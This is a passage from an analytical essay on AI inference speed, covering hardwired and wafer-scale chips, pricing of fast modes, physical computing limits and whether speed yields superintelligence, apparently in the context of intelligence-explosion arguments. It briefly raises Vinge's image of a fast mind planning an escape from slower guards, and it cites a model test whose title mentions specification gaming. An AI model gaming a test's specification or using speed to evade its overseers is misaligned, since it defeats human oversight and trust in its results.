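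OpenAI charges more for faster service. Its list price for GPT-6 Astra is $50 per million output tokens at standard speed, $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast mode. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a guaranteed speed of more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ultrafast, which OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced in August, runs the same model at up to 750 tokens a second, about 150 times the average adult's reading speed. Customers who pay for Ultrafast must want the extra speed for something other than reading the output as it is generated.

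OpenAI's suggested uses for Ultrafast include finding the cause of a computer failure while the system is still down, checking transactions while market conditions are changing, and solving a caller's problem without interrupting the conversation. The trading firm Jane Street is an early customer, although its published comment is about helping programmers work with more focus. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them complete several rounds in a working day.

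The company has also committed money to this kind of speed. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a multi-year agreement to buy reportedly up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, the chipmaker whose hardware runs Ultrafast.

Prices don't show how many customers pay them. Ultrafast began as a limited preview, and OpenAI includes it in only one ChatGPT Pro subscription, Pro 500, and not in the $200-a-month plan, so the market for it may be small. The prices are also for speeds at which long jobs still take minutes or hours, so they aren't evidence of what anyone would pay to cut a single answer from 100 milliseconds to 10.

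Anthropic gives the premise some support by recommending fast mode for debugging and other interactive work, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where it considers speed less important. Long chains of calls occur in those autonomous tasks, but the advice is mostly compatible with the argument about such chains, because the value of a faster run depends on when someone will use the result. Someone who starts a job in the evening and won't look at it until morning gains nothing if it finishes at midnight instead of four in the morning. OpenAI's researchers also start jobs in the evening, but they need each result to decide on the next experiment, so faster runs let them do more experiments.

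### What remains of the premise

A narrow version of premise 2 holds. A faster answer is no better for a person who wants one particular answer, already gets it too quickly to notice a delay, and has nothing else that depends on when it arrives. Many everyday requests are like this, and companies that serve only such requests may find that lower prices or better answers attract customers but more speed does not.

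In Christensen's account, manufacturers then tend to keep improving the product and look for more demanding customers, who can still use the improvement and will pay well for it. For fast chips, those customers include trading firms, research laboratories and companies that run large numbers of AI agents. Ordinary users may also find new uses for the speed. One Hackaday commenter recalled that once pictures loaded without a wait, people moved on to video, and then companies tried to stream video games.

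The narrow version is too weak to support the objection's third step. The AI researchers in Yudkowsky's series form a long chain of machine users, because each generation of chips depends on the work they did with the previous one. No person has to notice how fast any step is. Only a limit on the chips or on the research could stop them from speeding up.

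## What is gained and lost when a model is built into a chip?

Building a model permanently into a chip makes it much faster, because the chip no longer has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers that define it, from memory. But changing those weights then requires making a new chip. The objection's fourth premise, that specialised chips can make AI seem instantaneous, is already true of short answers from a small model. However, an intelligence explosion depends on replacing each model with a better one, and having to make a new chip each time delays that.

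### Why a powerful chip is slow for one user

To write each token, a language model runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions. In most small models, these use every weight once. The result is a score for each possible next token. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and goes through all the weights again for the next one.

The usual chip for this work is the graphics processor, or GPU, which does thousands of calculations in parallel and can run any model. It has room for only a small fraction of the weights beside its arithmetic circuits. The rest are in separate memory chips, and the GPU has to fetch them again for every token. For one stream of text, its speed therefore cannot exceed

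tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver in a second. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs has a bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes a second, according to Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, or 4.8 terabytes for each GPU. Eight billion weights of one byte each take up 8 gigabytes. One H200 can read them at most 600 times a second, so it can write at most about 600 tokens a second for one user.

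The arithmetic could run far faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a newer Nvidia GPU, the B300, running a model with 1.7 billion weights for one user. Each token took 2.15 milliseconds. If all the power the GPU drew had gone into the necessary multiplications and additions, each token would have taken 1.9 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the time.

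Engineers can raise the 600-token bound in several ways. Storing each weight in half a byte doubles it. Splitting the model evenly across eight GPUs lets them read their shares at the same time, though they lose time exchanging results. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens.

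GPUs serving one user run far below the limit set by their memory bandwidth. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only about 42 billion of them for each token, or 42 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Eight B200 GPUs can together read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 1,500 tokens a second. The best result Shan and colleagues recorded with conventional software at that precision was 136 tokens a second. TileRT, software that serves one request at a time, reached 494. Most software runs a model as thousands of small programs in succession, and starting, stopping and coordinating them takes time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute more than a millisecond per token on the B300 to such overheads, enough to keep it below 1,000 tokens a second however small the model.

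Operators accept this because the bottleneck matters much less when many people share a GPU, since the chip can use each weight it fetches for every user's next token. When sixteen users shared the B300, its total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens a second and the energy per token fell by about two-thirds, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Operators of general-purpose chips therefore have to choose between high throughput and low latency, and they have good financial reasons to choose throughput.

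### Chips that give up some flexibility

Designers can avoid part of this waste by making a chip that does fewer things. Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, gives up relatively little. OpenAI intends it more for running language models than for training them, but it can run any of them. It still reads a model's weights from separate memory, at 15.4 terabytes a second, about three times the H200's rate, and its simpler layout removes many of the GPU's fixed delays. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*) checked tests at OpenAI's laboratory in which the chip generated more than 700 tokens a second for one user with the large model DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 with the smaller GPT-OSS.

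OpenAI (2026) reports that it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time as two to three years. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, and the company credits AI assistance with shrinking two main types of circuit by 8 and 10 per cent. Its engineers also used AI to write much of the low-level software.

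Those nine months are only part of the time it takes to make a new chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, and they expect most of the planned production at the end of 2027. Even with help from AI, Jalapeño will have taken more than three years to get from the first hires to large-scale use.

Cerebras and Groq went further and put the weights on the same chip as the arithmetic, in a fast kind of memory called SRAM. Cerebras makes each chip from most of a silicon wafer, a disc that factories normally cut into dozens of chips. Each chip holds 44 gigabytes and can read 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 4,000 times the H200's rate. It could write 2.6 million tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model, by the earlier formula. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives actual speeds with Llama 3.1 8B of about 2,000 tokens a second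 for Cerebras and about 600 for Groq. Memory bandwidth can no longer be Cerebras's bottleneck. A likelier cause is that a model's layers have to work one after another, and each result has to travel across the chip to the next layer.

The main drawback of SRAM is the space it takes up. A standard cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so a four-bit weight takes 24. Willison (2024) noted in *Cerebras Inference* that the Cerebras chip is 57 times as large as Nvidia's H100 GPU, yet its 44 gigabytes of SRAM cannot hold the largest models, which must run across several chips.

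### How Taalas wires in a model

Taalas saves that space by giving up the ability to rewrite the weights, which Gwern also suggests as a way to speed up AI. Its chip, the HC1, stores the weights in a read-only memory called mask ROM. A factory builds a chip in layers, printing each one through a patterned plate called a mask. In mask ROM, the pattern determines which wires each transistor connects to, and those connections encode the data.

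Taalas has kept some of the details secret. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), its co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that one transistor can both store a four-bit weight and carry out the associated multiplication. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which presents an open-source design from the same family, instead describes a chip that first reads the stored bits and then multiplies in separate circuits, an account based partly on a Taalas patent filing. In both accounts, the weights are right beside the arithmetic, so the chip never has to fetch them from outside.

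Taalas gives the HC1's area as 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that current equipment can print in one piece. The chip has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each of its 8 billion weights, even including the transistors used for everything else. A card with one chip draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500. The B300 in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test drew 461 watts while serving one user with a much smaller model.

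At about 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 is 28 times as fast as the H200's theoretical limit and more than eight times as fast as Cerebras with the same model. Smaller weights explain part of the speedup. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The Kaitchup, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, says the effect on quality is clear. But even if every weight had only 3 bits, the H200's limit would rise only to 1,600 tokens a second, so most of the speedup must have other causes.

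Some of the chip has to remain rewritable. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache's contents differ from one conversation to the next, so the HC1 holds them in SRAM instead of permanent wiring. Users can also change how much text the model considers at once, and they can load low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose effects the chip adds to those of the fixed weights. An adapter can fit a model to a particular task or style, but it is very unlikely to turn a small model from 2024 into a leading model of 2026.

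To put a different model on the chip, Taalas changes only two of its metal layers. Bajic says it takes two months from receiving a new model to having it in hardware. Taalas's vice-president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as adapting the chip to it in reasonable volumes. The delay may therefore matter more than the expense to a company that has already paid to train a large model.

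Larger models have taken longer to appear. When the HC1 came out in February 2026, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the same type of chip that spring and a leading model on a second-generation chip, the HC2, in winter. The HC2 was to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50 chips. In August, IT Masters Mag's *AMD adquiere Taalas para reforzar sus chips de inferencia AI* reported that the current chip still ran the small Llama model and that larger models were in development. This suggests that the spring plan had slipped.

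On 6 August, AMD (2026), one of Nvidia's main competitors, announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to add the technology to its future AI chips and sell systems that combine it with its own Instinct GPUs. *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November but gave no date for any product. AMD evidently sees hardwired models as a complement to flexible chips, which would still run any model that hasn't been built into silicon.

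### What a larger hardwired model would cost

Masks become a serious expense with a larger model. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to hardwire GPT-OSS 120B, a model with about 120 billion weights. The obvious method gives every weight its own small circuit that always multiplies by that weight. These circuits would cover 176,000 square millimetres, about 216 times the area of the HC1. Each part would hold different weights, so the design would need more than 200 different sets of masks, costing over $6 billion.

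Their cheaper method relies on the fact that a four-bit weight can have only 16 values. Suppose a chip has to multiply three inputs by 3 and add the results. It can add the inputs first and multiply once:

3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ = 3(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)

Each artificial neuron in the design has 2,880 inputs. The wiring groups inputs that have the same weight, so the neuron needs only 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The weights exist only in the pattern of wires connecting inputs to groups. The designers put these wires in the upper metal layers, where coarser and cheaper masks are good enough, and use the same masks on every chip for 60 of the 70 layers.

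The whole model would then fit on 16 chips. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later set of weights. They calculate a throughput of nearly 250,000 tokens a second across all users, which is not comparable with the HC1's 17,000 for a single user.

Updating the weights requires new chips, which reduces the saving. Over three years, the design would produce 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as a cluster of H100 GPUs if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as many if they changed every year. Monthly changes would cost more than $500 million a year at the same price per update. A company with enough customers might still pay that, but it would need a factory that could deliver a new set every month.

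Simpler weights would also reduce the circuitry needed to hardwire a model. *TOM* (2026) describes a chip for models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The chip's read-only memory saves space because bits that are zero need no circuitry. Like Liu and colleagues' design, it shows that hardwiring isn't limited to Taalas, but Taalas's HC1 is the one people can already use.

### A large gain that comes only once

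Experience with other specialised chips suggests that most of the gain comes from the first move to a new type of chip, so the leap from 600 tokens a second to 17,000 may not be the start of a steep trend. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used data on 2,613 processors to estimate how much a chip should improve from better transistors alone. They compared this with how much specialised chips had actually improved, and attributed the difference to better design.

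Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, in which computers repeat one fixed calculation over and over. By their figures, the first chips made for mining did roughly a thousand times as much work per square millimetre as an ordinary processor. Later mining chips improved another 510-fold, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only about 1.7. Graphics and video chips showed the same pattern. There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a chip, so once designers have found a good one, further design work adds little.

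A language model with frozen weights is about as fixed as a calculation can be. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculated the least energy it could use by counting only the energy of its multiplications and additions. For their 1.7-billion-weight model, this minimum was 0.89 millijoules per token. The B300 used 1,120 times the minimum when it served one user. In simulation, their own chip used 3.4 times the minimum with the same model, so further specialisation could cut its energy use by at most a factor of 3.4 without changing the model or the form of arithmetic.

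But changing the model can lower that minimum. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa redesigned the model and the chip together, the minimum fell by about two-thirds with no loss of quality. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also found that better design had improved chips for neural networks up to sixfold, because researchers were still inventing new methods. Their projections of how much improvement remained assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation, but Jalapeño already uses a 3-nanometre process. Their work is therefore poor evidence for a fixed ceiling on AI hardware, though it is good evidence that AI researchers could not keep speeding themselves up by repeatedly specialising the same chip, and would need better transistors or better models.

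### Faster answers and slower updates

Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas put a chip with the model built in on sale. Even with the promised two-month turnaround, a hardwired model is out of date sooner than one on a GPU, whose owner can replace it by loading a new file. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest horizon will grow by about half while the factory makes the chip, and after the chip has been in use for a year, the hardwired model's horizon will be about a fifteenth as long as the newest model's.

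Hardwiring suits a task that an old model already does well enough, such as sorting messages or checking prompts for abuse. It is much less suitable for research, where a better model can do work that the previous one could not. Supporters of hardwiring expect models to change less often. The Next Platform argued in February that major releases were getting further apart and that users become attached to particular models. But over the next nine months, Anthropic's best widely available model went from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much more capable Fable 5.2.

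Flexibility also has commercial value. In their article on Nvidia's GPUs, Shan and colleagues point out that an operator can switch GPUs between fast service and cheap service within hours as demand changes. An operator who buys the wrong number of specialised chips is left with idle machines or has to turn customers away.

A chip may not need frozen weights to be very fast. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's chip fixes the model's structure, including the number and size of its layers, but allows its owner to load new weights. In simulation, it generates 19,921 tokens a second for each of twelve users, which is faster than the HC1, though its model is only about a fifth the size of the HC1's. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) describes another compromise, which stores the main weights in dense memory that keeps its contents without power, and the adapters in SRAM. If designs like these work in practice, a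 chip can be very fast without the slow updating that comes from storing weights in the wiring.

Read-only memory still fits more weights into a given area. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights in 815 square millimetres on a 6-nanometre process. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's larger design holds a 4-billion-weight model in 750 square millimetres, even though it uses the newer 5-nanometre process. For a leading model with hundreds of billions of weights or more, that difference could mean many extra chips.

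### Whether a frozen model can design its successor

A model whose weights are fixed in a chip can still do research. A model on a GPU also has fixed weights between updates, and whatever it learns during a job is in the text it has read and written. A hardwired model could therefore design its successor while GPUs did the training, which has to change the weights constantly. OpenAI's models have already helped design a chip for future models while running on Nvidia's GPUs.

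The time saved depends heavily on the wait for the factory. Suppose a new model's first job is to do the research for the next model, and that this would take it *W* months at ordinary speed. The factory needs *F* months to build the model into a chip, which will then run it *s* times faster. The model can start work on GPUs and move to the chip when it is ready. If *W* is less than *F*, the research is finished before the chip arrives. Otherwise it takes

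*F* + (*W* − *F*)/*s* months

With a two-month wait and a chip that writes 17,000 tokens a second instead of 50, *s* is 340:

| Research time on GPUs alone | Research time with a hardwired chip |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month |
| 6 months | 2 months and 9 hours |
| 2 years | 2 months and 2 days |

The chip makes two years of research nearly twelve times faster and six months of research three times faster, but it does not speed up one month of research. A chip ten times faster would save only a few more hours or days, because almost all the remaining time is spent waiting for the factory. Yudkowsky's series does not include this wait. If the wait stayed at two months, the generation time could not approach zero, which would rule out singular growth.

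A slower chip with loadable weights can easily beat a hardwired one. The Cerebras chips behind OpenAI's Ultrafast mode reach 750 tokens a second, 15 times the ordinary speed. At that rate, six months of research would take 12 days, with no wait for a new chip. The hardwired chip would finish sooner only if the research would have taken more than about two and a half years at ordinary speed. This estimate also favours the hardwired chip, because it assumes the chip could run a leading model as fast as the HC1 runs a small one, which nobody has yet shown.

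AI researchers could avoid the wait by using chips that hold the previous generation's model, since those would be ready on the first day. The older model would do 340 times as much thinking as it could on a GPU, but it would lack whatever abilities made the new one better. The two could also work together, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose for their chip, with a small, fast model on the chip drafting tokens and a large model on GPUs checking them. In their simulations, this made large models write up to 6.6 times faster for one user. The speed-up is far below 340 because the newest model still has to check every token, but its developers can update it whenever they like.

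All these figures cover only the time a model spends thinking. A hardwired researcher that finished its plans in a day would still have to wait for GPUs to run the experiments and train the next model. If it discovered a better structure for models, changing two metal layers might not be enough to build the new model into a chip. Bajic's two-month figure is for any new model, but circuits that fit one model's layers may not fit those of a very different one. Designing new circuits could take longer, since Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out.

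Frozen weights would be a greater handicap if AI systems came to learn on the job by changing their own weights. A GPU or a chip with loadable weights could save those changes every night, but a hardwired chip could save only what fit in its adapters. The rest would have to wait for the next chip.

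## How fast can hardware get before physics stops it?

Physical limits will eventually make hardware improvement level off, which rules out singular growth. But the known limits are far beyond today's chips, and none depends on what people can perceive. They would allow components to switch perhaps 100,000 times as fast as computers now run, and the world's total computing power to grow roughly a billionfold.

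### The limit on any physical change

A computer calculates by changing its physical state, for example by switching a transistor from off to on. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that this takes at least

*t* = πħ/2*E*

where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster change, and one joule allows at most about 6 × 10³³ changes a second.

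In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits, according to Sandberg's survey of physical limits. That is more than 10³⁰ times faster than Nvidia's H100 GPU, which performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer, whose matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, but the calculation shows that even the most extreme computer has a finite speed.

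Lloyd's figure is also a measure of throughput, totalled across 10³¹ bits. Each bit could change about 5 × 10¹⁹ times a second, or nearly 20 billion times in the third of a nanosecond light needs to cross a ten-centimetre machine. Distant parts of the computer would therefore have to work almost independently, and a single chain of steps could run at only a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁰ steps a second.

### Limits for ordinary matter

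A computer made of ordinary atoms has a much lower speed limit. By Margolus and Levitin's formula, a change that takes a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) needs at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is more than a quarter of the energy that holds two carbon atoms together, so a computer that switched much faster would start to break its own chemical bonds. Sandberg, following the engineer Eric Drexler, puts the limit at about 10¹⁵ transitions a second.

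Individual electronic and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, or a thousand femtoseconds. Whole processors are slower, running at a few billion clock cycles per second, because a signal has to pass through many transistors in each cycle and a faster clock produces more heat than the chip can easily shed. Sandberg estimates that current computers are about 100,000 times slower than the limit for ordinary matter.

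Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most ordinary calculations erase information. For example, if a computer adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, the original two numbers can't be recovered from the result.

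Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to make a rough estimate of the maximum energy efficiency of AI chips. A chip that combines two 8-bit numbers into one takes in 16 bits and keeps 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, compared with about 10¹³ on current chips. That would be a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The present type of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so the rest would require a new technology.

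A reversible computer might in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so does not have to erase bits. The limit constrains how much computing a power station can support, but it does not directly set latency. A chip could reach the limit while running quite slowly.

### Why a fast computer has to be small

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, and no signal can go faster. If every part of a computer has to receive information from its centre within a time *t*, the whole machine must fit inside a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The number of bits it can hold is then at most

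*N* = (4π/3)(*ct*)³*n*

where *n* is the number of bits that fit into a unit of volume. Making *t* ten times shorter leaves room for only a thousandth as many bits.

Sandberg takes one bit per atom as the likely limit for storage. Light travels about 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, and a diamond sphere with that radius contains about 20 billion atoms. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which take up 24 billion bits even at three bits each, so the sphere would be slightly too small to hold it. At that limit, no computer made of atoms could read all of even this small model within a femtosecond.

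The speed of light is far from limiting today's fastest chips. The HC1, the Taalas chip with Llama built into it, takes about 59 microseconds to generate a token. Light travels nearly 18 kilometres in that time, and the chip is less than 3 centimetres across. If a signal crossed the entire chip at the speed of light once for each of the model's 32 layers, the crossings would take about 3 nanoseconds in total, short enough for more than 300 million tokens a second. Real wires and arithmetic circuits are much slower than that, but the speed of light explains very little of the HC1's delay.

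### Clock rate and the speed of thought

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil argues that clock rates are a misleading guide to how fast an AI could think, because nothing useful happens in a single tick. People sometimes estimate an AI's speed by comparing a GPU's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with neurons, which typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. This comparison makes the AI seem to think at least ten million times faster.

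Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. On the A100 any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, however small the grids are. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must follow one another, so the time per token is about

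200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

This gives 50 tokens a second, with about 28 million ticks of the clock for each token.

These numbers are for efficient use of GPUs in about 2024, and later chips show that they are not a physical limit. The HC1 generates a token in less time than Erdil allows for one efficient multiplication. Its much smaller model explains part of the difference, but a faster clock cannot explain much of it. An A100 would need to run at about 480 gigahertz to become 340 times faster through clock speed alone, and the record for a processor cooled with liquid nitrogen is below 9 gigahertz.

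The same distinction helps answer a question from an online forum about "speed superintelligence", an AI that outdoes people by thinking thousands or millions of times faster. The questioner noted that processors had reached 3 gigahertz in 2002 and had sped up little since, and doubted that any would pass 50 gigahertz by 2062. The questioner couldn't see how future AI would think faster if it just ran on more processors. One person replied that a trained model would run faster with either faster processors or more of them working in parallel. The questioner was right about clock speeds, but the reply better fits the recent history of AI chips, in which engineers have cut the time per token by dividing each multiplication among more circuits and moving the weights closer to them.

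But parallel hardware can't remove every delay. In a comment on Erdil's post, an AI chip engineer proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 for a model with 175 billion weights, and that a brain-like network built this way could run about a million times faster than a brain. Another commenter objected that a network with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light would need more than 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre of it, so the whole machine could synchronize only about 300,000 times a second.

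The engineer answered that designers would divide the machine into many small chips joined by optical links. Each chip could then keep a fast clock, but signals would still take time to travel between distant layers. Even 300,000 steps a second would be 300 times the rate the engineer attributed to the brain. The stronger reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine is economic. The engineer conceded that slower systems that share their circuits among many calculations get far more value from the same silicon.

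### Physical limits and perceptible delays

A switch at the limit for ordinary matter could change state a trillion times in a thousandth of a second, and a hundred trillion times in a tenth of a second, which is roughly the shortest delay people notice after a mouse click. The HC1 can already finish a short answer before its user notices a wait, although its circuits are far from any of these limits. Physics therefore doesn't prevent chips from continuing to improve after people stop noticing the difference.

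Distance is the one case in which a physical limit on speed comes close to what people can perceive. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so in a tenth of a second they can reach a computer about 10,500 kilometres away and return. A person in London who uses a computer in Sydney, some 17,000 kilometres away, may notice the delay however fast that computer is, though a nearer computer would shorten it.

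### Hawkins's objection

A limit on hardware might still rule out a singularity, even if the limit has nothing to do with human perception. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and later the brain-research company Numenta, argued this in June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked technologists about the singularity. He accepted that computers might help to design better computers and speed up progress for a while. But he said there are "limits to how big and fast computers can run", so people would end up in the same place, only a little sooner.

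In the magazine's collected replies, Hawkins also argues that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, all of which are limited. He thinks machines may well surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly, but expects "no runaway growth in intelligence". He dislikes the word "singularity" because in physics it refers to a quantity that becomes infinite.

Hawkins's argument does rule out infinite speed. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer has a maximum speed, and a larger computer needs more matter and its signals take longer to cross it. Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's series must therefore fail before they reach their final dates. But an intelligence explosion only requires machines to get far past the human level, and a finite limit prevents that only if it is low. Hawkins doesn't establish how high the limit is, or that people would reach the same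 point only "a bit" later on their own.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better chips could increase computing power by about 6 orders of magnitude, based on Landauer's limit, and that making more chips, powered by energy collected on Earth, could add about 5. The second estimate assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 per cent in 2025, could rise a hundredfold and that solar power could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold, which together give a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

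Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, uses a more cautious ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ calculations a year. It assumes that chips reach the best efficiency possible for the current type, about 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule. It also assumes that computing is limited to 1 per cent of the energy that the Earth radiates each year, because much more waste heat could harm the environment. The ceiling is nearly 9 orders of magnitude above a 2023 estimate of the most that all the world's AI hardware could do in a year, 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. The gap has narrowed since then because companies have installed a great deal of hardware.

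| Estimate | What could grow | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Switching speed in ordinary matter | About 5 |
| Forethought | Calculations per joule, current type of chip | About 2 |
| Forethought | Calculations per joule, up to Landauer's limit | About 6 |
| Forethought | Number of chips, using energy collected on Earth | About 5 |
| Forethought | Number of chips, using all the sun's energy | About 14 |
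| *GATE* | Total calculations a year | About 9 |

The estimates are very uncertain. *GATE* lets users set a ceiling between 8.6 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10⁴¹ calculations a year, which is 5 to 12 orders of magnitude above the 2023 estimate. Sandberg fitted curves that level off to historical data on computing power per dollar and got a median of about 20 further orders, with a 95 per cent chance of at least 5. The median is hard to believe for ordinary chips, because if energy use per calculation can fall by only 6.5 orders, a chip that improved by 20 orders would draw trillions of times as much power. An improvement of 5 orders is much easier to reconcile with physics.

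Growth would probably slow well before it reached any of these ceilings. *GATE* represents this by multiplying the growth rate of hardware efficiency by

(log *H*max − log *H*)/(log *H*max − log *H*₀)

where *H* is the current efficiency, *H*₀ the starting efficiency and *H*max the ceiling. The factor begins at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. With 6 orders of magnitude available, the same research effort that once doubled efficiency in a year would take about two years per doubling after the first 3 orders. The formula is an assumption, but some slowdown of this kind is likely, and it supports part of Hawkins's case.

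Forethought notes that a higher ceiling makes an explosion faster as well as larger, because accelerating progress has longer to build up speed. Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is an extreme example. Increasing serial speed by 5 orders of magnitude takes about 17 doublings, which would last 34 years at a steady two years each. In the series they would take about 16 minutes less than four years, so a ceiling at that height would prevent speed from becoming infinite but leave nearly all of the explosion intact. If the series fails much earlier, it will be because the researchers cannot keep to its schedule.

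## Does a faster machine become a more intelligent one?

Extra speed can make a machine more intelligent only if its method gets better results from more computing. The machine usually also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. AI systems have both in games, formal mathematics and much of programming. They often lack them in open-ended research, where agents given large amounts of computing have recently produced little.

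Yudkowsky's series does not depend on this step, but an intelligence explosion requires machines that far surpass humans in which problems they can solve, as well as in how quickly they solve them.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind that thinks as a person does but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, which he found hard to define. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. At a million times the normal rate, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but he doubted that this would produce any human insight.

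Vinge still took weak superhumanity seriously. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have a year to plan an escape for every half-minute the guards experienced.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a mind that works like a human one but much faster a "speed superintelligence". *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's examples. A software copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times the brain's speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the brain's speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

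People would accomplish much more than a dog in those thousand years because they record what they learn, build tools and correct earlier mistakes, so their knowledge accumulates. The dog example is good evidence that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that can already do research.

Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. AI researchers could in principle do their own rewiring. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains this by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. A fast mind and a deep mind are directly good at different tasks, but each might eventually build the other, and then both could indirectly do the same things.

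A fast mind can take that route only if it is already good enough to find improvements. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three AI models tried to speed up a program that trains a small image-recognition network. The best existing program took 1.98 seconds on one GPU. Each model had five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Fable 5 improved on the program, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, and the experimenters had to start them from a slower one. At 17,000 tokens a second, a model could write 100 million tokens in under two hours instead of the 23 days it would need at 50 tokens a second, but that speed would only have made Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 get stuck sooner.

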